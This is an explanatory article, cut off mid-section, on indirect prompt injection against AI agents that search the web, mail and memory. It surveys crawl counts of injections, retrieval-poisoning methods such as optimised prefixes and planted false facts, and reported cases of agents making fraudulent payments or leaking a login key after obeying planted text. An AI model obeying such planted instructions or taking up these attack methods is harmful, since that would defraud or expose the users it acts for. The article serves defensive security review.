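# Who can give instructions to an AI agent that finds its own sources

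## What changes when an agent chooses its own sources

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as a search engine, a mailbox or a browser. If someone asks it to compare three suppliers, it writes its own queries, opens a dozen pages, looks through some old emails and returns a recommendation. The person did not choose most of the text behind that recommendation and may never see it. Other people wrote it, and one of them may have included instructions for the agent. When the writer has no authority to instruct the agent, security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Microsoft's security response team, describes it as widely regarded as the foremost security threat to agents.

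An agent's exposure depends a good deal on how it gets the text it reads. A user who pastes in a paragraph has chosen it and probably glanced at it. In autonomous retrieval, the agent decides what to search for, open or recall, and adds what it finds to the text it works from.

### How the context grows

A model's context is all the text it has available when it produces its next step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this text builds up in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program starts with a list containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. Each message in the list has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority). A server arranges the list into one prompt and converts it into tokens, the numbered pieces of text that a model processes. The model then either gives a final answer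 or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the agent program runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools. A single turn of conversation can involve hundreds of calls, and the next turn's prompt still includes the earlier history.

In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) write the rule for updating an agent's context as cₖ = cₖ₋₁ ⊕ τₖ. Each step appends a new record, including whatever the tool returned, to the existing context. Nothing is removed, so the model processes a planted sentence again at every step after it arrives. Wen and colleagues grouped an undefended agent's results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, by when the planted text first appeared. In tasks of four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.53% of the time when the text arrived in the first round, 15.38% in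 the second, 5.88% in the third and never in the fourth. Differences between the tasks may explain some of that gap, but we would expect earlier attacks to succeed more often if the context keeps every record.

When a run exceeds the model's context limit, the program condenses the history. Bolin writes that in an early version of Codex, the model summarised the conversation and its summary became the new starting text. A claim from a stranger's web page could remain in that summary, labelled with the assistant's role and with no record of where it came from.

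### One stream, no dependable mark

Roles may not settle who is speaking to a language model, though something like them does in most software. A database, for example, accepts parameterised queries, which keep a visitor's input apart from the command so that the database engine can never run the input as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no counterpart to this. A model predicts the next token from the text so far, whatever that text is, and the post concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely. Delimiters, role labels and warnings help but don't create a hard boundary, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026).

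Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, tried to prove this as a theorem. A model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and uses the same conversion for trusted and untrusted text. Suppose the best possible classifier is given only the model's internal numbers for a passage and must guess whether the text was trusted or untrusted, with both kinds equally common. Its error rate is ½ × (1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 (the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of numbers) to 1 (the distributions never overlap). The classifier still errs 5% of the time when TV is 0.9, and its error rate reaches zero only when TV is 1.

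The overlap is obvious for single words, since "the" has the same embedding in an order and in a product review. For later stages of processing, where the model has taken the surrounding text into account, the proof assumes some overlap rather than deriving it. It also doesn't estimate the size of the error in any real model, or cover designs that enforce separation from outside, such as having ordinary software decide which tool calls may go ahead. Designers can therefore use the theorem to rule out the model itself as the source of a guarantee, but it is little help in predicting how often a given agent will go wrong.

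In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from a model's internal activity, which tag it was processing. When they relabelled user messages as tool output, the classifier still scored them as 76–88% user text across four open models, and never as more than 20% tool output. The models' internal representation of who was speaking depended largely on the style of the text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent give away a private file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command registered least as user text and 70% when it registered most.

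The same paper also reports a contrasting result from an earlier test on an agent, in which stock injections succeeded only 0–2% of the time against every model but one. Ye and colleagues attribute this to models having memorised familiar attacks, and they cite human testers who succeed nearly 100% of the time against models with excellent benchmark scores. They took internal measurements only on models of up to 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial systems may behave differently. Current models resist many planted instructions, but nobody can yet rely on the label to make them do so.

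### Direct and indirect injection

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" to describe the mixing of trusted and untrusted content in one context, by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). In direct injection, the user is the adversary and types the hostile instruction into the ordinary interface. In indirect injection, the user is honest, and the attacker cannot edit either the developer's instructions or the user's request, so the attacker puts text where the agent will come across it (*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, 2026). The user then sets off the attack by making a sensible request.

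Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea of indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. Greshake and colleagues studied what happens when someone else supplies the prompt. They tested this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4 assistant, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Instructions on the page changed the assistant's behaviour even when the user could not see them. The other delivery routes they listed included search results, email, code repositories, document collections, copied text and stored conversations.

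A filter that inspects only a document cannot tell whether an instruction in it is an injection, because that depends on what the user asked the agent to do. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document with a line telling the reader to send the completed report to a given address. The line is content to report if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

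### From pasting to browsing and remembering

The ways in which text reaches an agent can be put in order, from the narrowest to the widest.

| How text arrives | Who selects it | Does the user see it first? | When the set of possible texts closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user pastes or attaches it | The user | Usually, apart from hidden parts | When the user sends the message |
| The agent searches a fixed collection | The agent, through its query and the search software's ranking | Rarely | Before the task starts |
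| The agent searches the open web | The agent, from whatever a search engine ranks highly | No | Only as the agent opens each page |
| The agent follows links and recalls memories | The agent, steered by what it has already read or stored | No | Not before the task ends |

Pasted text is usually the safest source, but users can paste text without knowing everything it contains. Greshake and colleagues point to an exploit in which a website inserted a hostile prompt into the snippet that a visitor copied from it. Attached files pose the same problem, probably more often. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for agents under this kind of attack, lists local files among the untrusted surfaces, alongside email and web pages. Even a user who has looked at a file may not have seen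 everything in it. A browser window, for example, doesn't display comments in a page's code, but an agent may well receive them.

Models also have trouble telling where pasted material ends when nobody is attacking them. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) had 20 models edit a pasted text with a stray remark from the user typed below it. The chat interface may record which part was pasted, but the model usually receives the whole message as one block. Every model sometimes incorporated the remark into the edited text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. Putting markers around the pasted part lowered the rate from 19.0% to 2.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32.0% to 11.7% for GPT-5.6-sol. The models treated the user's words as pasted material, which is the reverse of an injection, so the figures are evidence of a missing boundary but do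 not estimate how often a model would follow a pasted command.

When an agent searches a fixed collection, such as a set of product manuals frozen for the task, it takes over choosing what to read. It turns the user's question into a query, the search software returns the best-matching passages, and those passages enter the context before anyone has looked at them. A fixed collection has the advantage of being finite, so someone could in principle read all of it beforehand. But it is still only as trustworthy as the documents put into it, and a reviewer would have to count how many people could have added to it. A live mailbox is not a fixed collection, because new mail can arrive while the agent is working.

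On the open web nobody can do that reading in advance, because a page's publisher can edit it up to the moment the agent opens it. The publisher can also work on the page's search ranking in the meantime. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) counts chatbots with a search feature and small programs that pull prices from shop listings among the exposed products, along with full browsing agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also treats searching chatbots as exposed, but finds agents more vulnerable because they draw on several sources, chain tool calls and act with less oversight.

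Once an agent follows links, the pages it reads begin to determine which pages it reads next, so a stranger who controls one page can lead it to another. Chang and colleagues describe attacks split between two pages. Each page may look harmless alone, so a filter that checks pages one at a time may pass both. Attacks can also persist in the agent's memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a document that turns up in a routine web search, alters the agent's long-term memory and affects an unrelated session weeks later. Chang and colleagues warn that a rule stored from an untrusted source can later be retrieved as trusted guidance. A user watching the later task would see nothing wrong, because the hostile text arrived during an earlier one.

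Chatbots can be attacked through text their users didn't write, such as pasted snippets and doctored CVs, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) draws the line between chatbots and agents too sharply when it confines a chatbot's attack surface to what the user types. The two differ by degree in who selects the text, how much of it the model reads and whether anyone checks it first. The amount matters because a careful person can check one attachment but can't review everything an agent reads over hundreds of tool calls.

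### Permission to publish is not authority to instruct

Few of the strangers in these examples needed to break into anything. The job candidate was entitled to submit a CV, and a shop is entitled to describe its goods. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between roles: whoever writes a web page decides what it contains, and a tool provider decides what data the tool returns, but neither has the right to redefine the user's task. An injection succeeds when the agent gives the text an authority that its writer never had. David C's post compares this to a "confused deputy", the security term for a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges gets to act on their behalf.

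Wang and colleagues also tested how much a writer can influence users without exceeding the right to publish. A seller controlled only the material about its own product and added general directions telling any agent that read it to keep the product in focus, connect it to the user's needs and offer help with the next step. The seller knew nothing about the user and changed no facts. The agent, running on GPT-5, added the personal details from the user's notes and history. Simulated users then approved the seller's product more often in all 18 combinations of test environment and user model, by an average of 77.4 percentage points in the most affected environment and 33.7 in the least. Real people may be harder to persuade than simulated ones, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model. Still, the resulting advice could be accurate, relevant and within the agent's permissions, so a check for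 false statements or forbidden actions could find nothing wrong with it.

Developers have tried to write the distinction into their rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* names OpenAI itself, developers and users as sources of instructions and ranks them. Under the first version of the Model Spec, quoted by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, models should by default treat instructions inside file attachments and tool outputs as information. That is the right default, but following it depends on the model's ability to tell whose text it is reading. A user can also give a document authority, for instance by asking the agent to follow the steps in a manual. Chang and colleagues hold that this authority stays within the user's task and the system's policies, so an instruction is not authorised merely because it appears in a trusted source.

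Anyone securing an agent, or judging whether someone else has secured one, starts by listing who can write to the sources it reads, then tests whether text planted by one of those writers would turn up in a search. Company search, the web and stored memory each need separate checks. The next step is to apply the two main remedies. Trust tiers rank sources by how far their text may influence the agent, and retrieval scoping limits the sources it may read for a given task. Both need testing under attack before anyone decides what the agent may do unsupervised.

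## Counting who can write to what the agent reads

A security review of an agent can begin before anyone tests the model, with a list of writers. A writer is any person, organisation or program able to place text where the agent may read it. The writer set for a task is all the writers whose text could reach the agent's context during that task. Drawing it up takes four steps:

1. List every source the agent can reach with the tools and permissions it has for the task, including sources it rarely uses.
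2. For each source, note who can add or change text there, what it costs them to do so, and what check (if any) establishes who they are.
3. Add the indirect routes, which are links, content embedded from elsewhere, tool outputs and messages from other agents.
4. Merge the lists, counting each writer once.

In symbols, W = ⋃ W(s), where W(s) is everyone who can write to source s and the union is over all the sources the agent could reach. The sources it reads in one run are only a sample of these.

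Text that the agent reads can lead it to new sources, so the reviewer has to build the list of sources in rounds. The reviewer starts with what the agent can open directly, adds anything those sources could lead it to within its permissions, and repeats until nothing new turns up. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of steering in ordinary conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When an agent searched several times for one request, its later queries drew increasingly on the results of the earlier ones.

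An agent may use different sources on its next run, so a log of the sources it has already used is not enough for this count. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) sent each of 100 queries to three Google products twice at the same moment. On average, the number of sources common to both runs divided by the number that appeared in either was 0.78 for ordinary Google Search, 0.66 for the AI Overviews shown above its results and 0.46 for the chatbot model Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attacker may also write to sources that are not in the log.

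### A hotel booking, source by source

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that books travel. An employee asks it to book three nights in Leeds within company policy, which caps the price at £150 a night. The assistant can pay with a company card. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

In the simplest version, the employee attaches two documents, the travel policy and a conference invitation, and the assistant can read nothing else. Three people in the finance team can edit the policy. Two conference staff wrote the invitation and pasted in a descriptive paragraph from each of four hotels. That makes nine writers. The hotels are easy to miss because the employee got the invitation from the organisers, but the assistant also reads the hotels' marketing text.

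Suppose the assistant can also search mail and shared files. All 400 of the company's staff can save files to the shared drive, and 60 people at partner firms can edit some of its folders. The three finance staff are already among the 400, so the attachments add only six new writers, for a total of 466. The mailbox's writer set has no such limit, because it includes anyone who knows or guesses the employee's address. If 1,900 outside addresses wrote to the employee last year, that figure leaves out everyone else who could have written. Google lists emails, documents and calendar invites as possible carriers of hostile instructions. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an attack may not need the user to ask for anything. The count should therefore also cover tasks that the assistant starts by itself, such as sorting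 new mail.

Next, the assistant opens ten web pages run by ten different operators: six hotel sites, two booking sites, a review page and a forum thread. The booking pages carry descriptions by 50 other hotels, the reviews and forum posts come from 50 people, and 12 outside companies supply adverts, maps and chat windows. Assuming no overlap, the ten pages have 122 writers. Searches often return more than ten pages. Amani and colleagues found an average of 43 addresses per prompt for ChatGPT, 41 for Grok, 17 for Claude and 14 for DeepSeek. The user sees few of them, since the answers cited about 34% of the addresses returned for DeepSeek, 20% for Claude, 13% for ChatGPT and under 2% for Grok.

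Finally, the assistant recalls old sessions. Its notes may contain text from anyone who could write to the sources it used in any earlier session that could store something, so the count includes those people too. If an earlier session browsed the open web, switching off browsing for today's booking does not bring the count back down to 466, even if the owner of a hostile page has since deleted it. The security company Forcepoint has published a threat model for attacks that use stored memories, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (2026).

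| What the assistant reads | Writers behind one run (illustrative) | Who could have written to it | Cheapest way in | Identity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two attachments | 9 | The same 9 | Get text into a document the employee will attach | The employee's own judgement |
| Mail and shared files | 14 | 460 account holders, plus anyone who has the address | Send one email | A login for files, very little for mail |
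| Ten web pages | 122 | Anyone who can publish a page or post on one | Open a free forum account | A working email address, at most |
| Old sessions | Unknown, unless the notes record their sources | Anyone who could write to an earlier session's sources | Any of the routes above, at an earlier date | Whatever applied at the time |

Once a source is open to the public, the number of writers is no longer informative, and the last two columns matter more. Adding 60 partners to a set that already includes every email user barely changes its size. The partners may still deserve attention, because the company's files look more trustworthy to the assistant than a stranger's message does. But the company knows who they are and can hold them to a contract. A useful summary of a writer set therefore gives the easiest way in, the weakest identity check, and the number of writers if it is finite.

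### Indirect routes

The hotels quoted in the invitation are indirect writers, and other indirect writers are harder to spot. A room-availability service may look like a single trusted tool, but if it returns descriptions that the hotels wrote, each hotel is a writer. If the assistant negotiates with a hotel's own agent, everyone who can write to what that agent reads also counts as a writer, and the company will rarely be able to list them all. If the assistant has permission to follow a link in an email, anyone who can write to the linked page counts too.

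Web pages also come with text that browsers never display. A server sends headers (short technical fields) ahead of each page, and some sites publish a file called llms.txt addressed to AI systems. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) scanned the headers of 217 million web responses and found 7,959 sites sending headers aimed at AI agents, including 30 injection attempts. A companion scan of llms.txt files from 113,457 sites, by the same security company, Signals Corps, found two injection attempts. This text matters only if the agent's browsing tool passes it to the model, so the reviewer should check what the tool returns.

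### From writers to risk

Most people who could write to an agent's sources will never attack it. To get from a writer set to a risk, it helps to split the risk into four chances: that someone plants hostile text, that the agent retrieves it, that the model follows it, and that the resulting action does harm. Each chance is conditional on the one before:

P(harm) = P(planted) × P(retrieved, if planted) × P(followed, if retrieved) × P(harm, if followed)

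Suppose, again for illustration, that somebody has planted hostile text in a source the assistant can reach for one booking in 50. The assistant retrieves that text 30% of the time. When it does, the model follows the text 4% of the time, and when the model follows it, half the cases do harm, such as paying the wrong account. The chance of harm is 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.00012, or 12 bookings in every 100,000. If a fraudster decides to attack this particular company, the first probability becomes 1 and the chance of harm rises to 0.006, or 6 in 1,000, even before the fraudster does anything to raise the other three probabilities.

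The formula gives poor estimates when its inputs are averages from unrelated settings. For example, the rate at which models follow random instructions while summarising pages may be a poor estimate of how often an agent follows carefully written instructions while paying for a room. The chance of retrieval needs to be tested separately on the system in question. There is now some evidence from the public web on the chance that someone has planted text.

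### What a crawl of 1.2 billion pages found

The most detailed count is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, which Soheil Khodayari and three colleagues released in April 2026. They processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (named servers, such as a company's main website). Software searched every page and header for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 27,860 matches. Many of these came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches by hand, some of them in groups. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages.

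Khodayari and colleagues also worked out what kind of writer had placed each one:

| Who placed the text | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site operators | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors, such as people posting job adverts | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| Commenters | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |
| Total | 12,075 | 9,676 | 285 |

Commenters account for 81 of the 285 affected hosts, or 28%, even though their percentage of the injections is very small. An operator can put the same line on thousands of pages by changing one server setting, and 5,408 of the operators' injections were in headers. That is far more than the 30 attempts Andrews found, but part of the gap may be due to different definitions of an injection, since Khodayari and colleagues accepted every header that matched one of their phrases. Contributors' injections were on 2,058 pages across just 25 hosts,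 but probably came from many separate people. The number of injections is therefore a poor guide to how many people are making them.

The researchers added servers found through two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the collection to 15,387 injections. They then classified the injections by purpose, and some had more than one. Most, 8,894, tried to disrupt the AI system, mainly by making it produce nonsense. To stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material was the aim of 4,093, while 3,096 tried to make bots reveal themselves and 1,521 promoted a product, a source or a job candidate. Only 13 tried to extract secrets. People reading the pages in a browser would have missed about 87% of the injections. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection.

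To estimate how often models follow such text, the team drew 100 distinct injections and gave each to 13 models in four page formats, for 5,200 trials. Each trial asked the model to summarise the page. On plain text, the 13 models complied in 3.9% of trials on average, and small models complied most often, at 8%. Average compliance fell to 1.1% when the model received the page's HTML code or a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and to 0.2% when it received the raw server response. Compliance was probably highest on plain text because that format removes the signs that a passage was hidden.

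The figures for HTML and raw responses are low partly because the models often failed to produce a usable answer when given these long formats. This happened in 20.3% of trials on HTML and 25.8% on raw responses, compared with 0.7% on plain text. In six trials, a model pointed out the injected instruction and still obeyed it.

### How often an agent would meet one

About one page in 124,000 contained an injection (9,676 of 1.2 billion). An agent that opens 1,000 random pages a day would encounter one about every 124 days, and the hotel assistant, at ten pages a booking, would encounter one in roughly 12,400 bookings. A provider whose agents open ten million pages a day in total would encounter about 81 a day. The medium, large and closed-source models in the trials followed 2.4% to 3.4% of injections on plain text. At those rates, two or three injections a day would succeed against the provider's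 agents, and most would probably do nothing worse than spoil a summary.

That last step is rough because the trials gave each distinct injection equal weight, whereas on the web 54 templates account for 95% of cases. The encounter rate is also an average, and all 9,676 pages sit on just 285 hosts. Most agents could browse for years without visiting any of those hosts, while a recruitment agent working through one affected job board might meet dozens of the pages in an afternoon.

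### Field reports from Google and Unit 42

Google's security researchers ran a similar search in *AI threats in the wild* (Brunner, Liu and Pande, 2026), also using Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain two to three billion pages. They looked for known phrases, had Gemini judge whether each match fitted the document around it, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search-engine promotion and some helpful guidance, in which site owners asked AI systems to add relevant context to their summaries. They also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete files, nearly all crude. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the post gives no underlying counts, so it is hard to judge how significant that growth is.

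Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, used its own security telemetry for *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), which describes twelve cases on live websites, including attempts to make agents buy a subscription, approve a job candidate or delete a database. It also describes a separate case, a page selling fake "military glasses" that carried hidden instructions for AI systems that review adverts. The team believes this was the first reported case of its kind and knows of no confirmed success against a working ad checker. The most common aim in the telemetry was to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). About three-quarters of the pages contained a single injected prompt, but one contained 24, hidden in several ways so that at least one might get through.

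The two companies' conclusions differ in tone. Unit 42 describes attackers actively weaponising the technique, while Google mostly saw individuals experimenting. They examined different material, and both sell or run products that benefit from public concern about the threat. Neither report measured how common injections are. Both companies expect attackers to get better, and there is some sign of this in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), which reported in August that criminals are developing tools for these attacks.

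### Why the base rate says little about a targeted attack

The rate for random pages describes an agent that comes across text by chance, when the text isn't aimed at anyone in particular. Attackers with a specific victim in mind try to get their page in front of the right agent. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, describes two campaigns, documented by the security company Zscaler, in which attackers manipulated search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find their sites. One site, disguised as software documentation, contained instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key, with the money going to the attackers. The other impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings.

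Zscaler tested the sites on its own agent with 26 different models. Four of them made the fraudulent payment. Two others judged the fake DeBank site genuine, but only when they had no trusted reference for the real one. A handful of pages like these would add almost nothing to a count of 1.2 billion, yet a programmer's agent searching for that software might find one on its first query. Similarly, if a fraudster emails the employee a fake change to the booking policy, the number of injections on the public web doesn't affect whether the hotel assistant will read that email.

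The counts also miss a lot. Common Crawl does not cover mailboxes, company drives, most social media or pages that require a login. A site can show a clean page to the archive's crawler and a hostile one to an AI agent. Searching for known phrases will miss instructions in other languages, in images, in disguised characters or in wording that nobody has catalogued. It will also miss sellers who steer recommendations without giving an obvious command. Unit 42 found pages that assembled their hidden text only after loading in a browser, so a search of the page's source would not find it. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their figure a lower bound, and nobody can yet say how far below the true number it is.

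### Do agents choose better sources than people do?

All this may exaggerate the danger, because an agent may be pickier than a person clicking through search results. Some evidence supports this. Injection rates in the Common Crawl study were lower on the 10,000 most popular domains and rose sharply beyond the top 100,000. Amani and colleagues found that agents cited more popular domains than those in their search results overall. In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), the median domain cited by one GPT search tool ranked 1,124th in popularity, compared with 2,352nd for ordinary search. The exception was product queries, which are probably the closest match to looking for a hotel.

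Other AI search products, by contrast, draw more on less popular sites than ordinary search does. Grossman and colleagues compared Google's products on thousands of queries. The top result came from one of the 1,000 most popular domains 52.7% of the time in ordinary search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Both AI products also retrieved significantly less from government and educational institutions. They were not significantly more likely to retrieve sites with known security threats, so less popular sites are not necessarily more dangerous. But *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found no safety advantage for AI search either, even though AI search returned fewer sources. Of the domains it returned, 37% did not appear in the traditional results. AI services also cite a wide range of sites. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit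 of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot, between 72% and 88% of the domains that each service cited appeared no more than twice.

Another weakness of the evidence for the objection is that it mostly concerns citations. An agent can use a page without citing it, so an answer that cites only reputable sources may also draw on much less reputable ones. Amani and colleagues traced between 14% and 53% of the claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to pages that the search had returned but the answer never cited.

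A domain's popularity also doesn't show who wrote the text on its pages. In the same study, reddit.com and youtube.com dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received, though neither appeared in Claude's. Both are among the best-known sites in the world, and both let the public post. In the Common Crawl study, job boards and shopping sites had elevated injection rates even among popular domains. A preference for well-known sites may lower the chance that an agent meets hostile text, and a company could reasonably include that in its estimate of risk. But the preference removes nobody from the writer set unless software stops the agent from opening other sites. For the hotel assistant, the reviewer should count everyone who can post in a forum thread, however reputable the forum.

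## Testing whether planted text would be retrieved

Someone who can write to one of an agent's sources still has to get the agent to read the text. A shared drive may hold 200,000 files, and an assistant that reads five files per search will never open most of them. The hotel example assumed that the assistant retrieves planted text 30% of the time. A reviewer can measure the actual rate without using hostile text.

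### How embedding search chooses documents

Many company search tools and agent memory stores work by comparing embeddings. Before anyone searches, an embedding model converts each document (or each passage of a long one) into a list of numbers called an embedding, or vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the agent sends a query, the model converts that too, and the search software ranks the documents by how close their vectors are to the query's. The K best matches, often five or ten, enter the agent's context.

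The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum you get by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. Dividing by the product of their lengths means that only their directions affect the score, which runs from −1 to 1. If vectors had only two numbers, a query at (3, 4) and a document at (4, 3) would score 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, while a document at (4, −3) would score 0. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

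A planted text p enters the context if it scores higher than the Kth-best genuine document. If s(K) is that document's score, the condition is sim(q, p) > s(K).

Suppose K is 5 and the hotel assistant searches the shared drive for hotels in Leeds that fit the travel policy. The five best genuine documents score 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.71 and 0.66. A planted note that contains only an instruction to pay a new account has little to do with hotels, so it scores 0.15 and is not retrieved. If the writer puts the same instruction inside a paragraph about Leeds hotels, the note might score 0.69. Only four genuine documents score higher, so the note ranks fifth and replaces the document at 0.66.

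The note would still be retrieved if 100,000 files on unrelated subjects were added to the drive, because none of them would score close to 0.69, but one more genuine document about Leeds hotels, scoring 0.70, would keep the note out of the results.

### One planted item in eleven collections

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), released in January and presented at the USENIX Security conference, reports the fullest test of this condition. (The lead author is not the Chang of the Microsoft study.) Most earlier experiments on indirect injection skipped the search step, for example by having the user ask about the latest email when that email was the hostile one. Chang and colleagues chose 100 queries from each of 11 public collections, planted a single item per query and counted how often it reached the top five results.

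A planted instruction with nothing added never reached the top five in any collection. The researchers then put a short prefix in front of it, whose only purpose was to raise the similarity score. Their software found each prefix by trying many candidates, keeping those that brought the text closest to the query and generating new candidates from the best ones. It could not see the documents in the collection or the inner workings of the embedding model. The prefix changed the results completely:

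| Collection | Documents | Planted item in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (web passages) | 8.8 million | 74.0% |
| ArguAna (arguments) | 87,000 | 77.5% |
| TREC-COVID (medical papers) | 171,000 | 87.6% |
| FiQA (financial questions) | 58,000 | 97.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 98.6% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 5.4 million | 99.8% |
| Five others | 26,000 to 5.2 million | 100% |

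Finding a prefix cost about $0.21 per query with small embedding models from OpenAI or Voyage AI, and at most $0.76 with a more expensive one from Alibaba. The team tested one embedding model on the 11 collections and eight on FiQA alone. The attack nearly always succeeded against all eight, so paying for a larger or newer embedding model is unlikely to protect against it.

Large collections were no safer than small ones. FEVER has about 60 times as many documents as ArguAna, but the planted item was retrieved more often in FEVER. The score of the fifth-best genuine document mattered more than the size of the collection. In NFCorpus, a medical collection where the attack never failed, that score averaged about 0.64. In MS MARCO it averaged 0.75 for the queries where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed. A company is therefore most vulnerable to this attack on questions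 that its own documents barely answer.

The result for text with no prefix is less reassuring than it sounds, because the planted instruction was unrelated to the queries, like the payment note in the Leeds example. In an appendix, Chang and colleagues instead planted false statements about the subject of the question, also with no prefix. These reached the top five results for 46% of queries on MS MARCO, 56% on Natural Questions and 100% on HotpotQA. A reviewer who tests only with unrelated instructions could easily find that none were retrieved and miss the problem.

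### From the search results to a leaked key

The same team tested the whole attack on an archive of real emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. They generated ten questions that the mailbox's owner might plausibly ask, planted one hostile email for each, and ran every test five times. In a system where several agents share the work, GPT-4o ran the code in the email and leaked a private login key in 80% of trials. A single GPT-4o agent doing the whole job did so in only 2% to 4% of trials.

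The search returned the hostile email in nearly every trial of both systems, so the difference must have arisen after retrieval. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code mistook the email's instruction for a reasonable request from a teammate because it had never seen the email. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the 80% figure is no guide to what a current one would do. The retrieval results should stay relevant for longer because they depend on the embedding model and the collection.

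These agents also rewrote the user's question before searching, sometimes heavily. In one task, emails with the optimised prefix still reached the top five every time, even though the attacker had prepared for the original wording. The rewriting did hamper a cruder attack that only copied the user's question into the email. Those emails reached the top five 56% of the time.

### False facts and planted instructions

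Instead of giving the agent an order, an attacker can plant a false statement, for example about a hotel's bank details. This may work just as well, and the search is more likely to retrieve it because it is already on the right subject.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, were the first to study planted text systematically. They separated two conditions for a successful attack: the search must retrieve the planted text, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. For each question they wrote five short false texts and put a copy of the question at the start of each. When they planted these among 2.7 million genuine texts, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions. The system read five texts per question, so all five could be false. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025)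 later presented an attack that needs only one planted text per question.

Two comparisons in *PoisonedRAG* show why both conditions matter. When Zou and colleagues planted copies of the question with nothing added, the search returned them every time, but the model gave the attacker's answer in only 2% to 6% of cases. When they planted an instruction to give a particular answer, the model gave that answer for 62% of questions on Natural Questions, 71% on MS MARCO and 93% on HotpotQA. Their default model was PaLM 2, which is now several generations old.

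More recent models seem much better at ignoring instructions than at spotting false evidence. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models would recommend an attacker's product or service when their search results already contained manipulated pages. Hidden instructions succeeded in 0.3% of cases on average. A page posing as an authoritative institution succeeded in 14.2%, several apparently independent pages that agreed with each other in 24.8%, and a set of pages citing one another in 37.2%. Across all methods, the success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

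Because Chen and colleagues placed the pages in the results themselves, their figures describe what happens after retrieval. These figures and the appendix results from Chang and colleagues suggest that false claims are more likely than blunt instructions to succeed both during retrieval and after it. The retrieval test should therefore include documents that read like ordinary information.

### What the attacker has to guess

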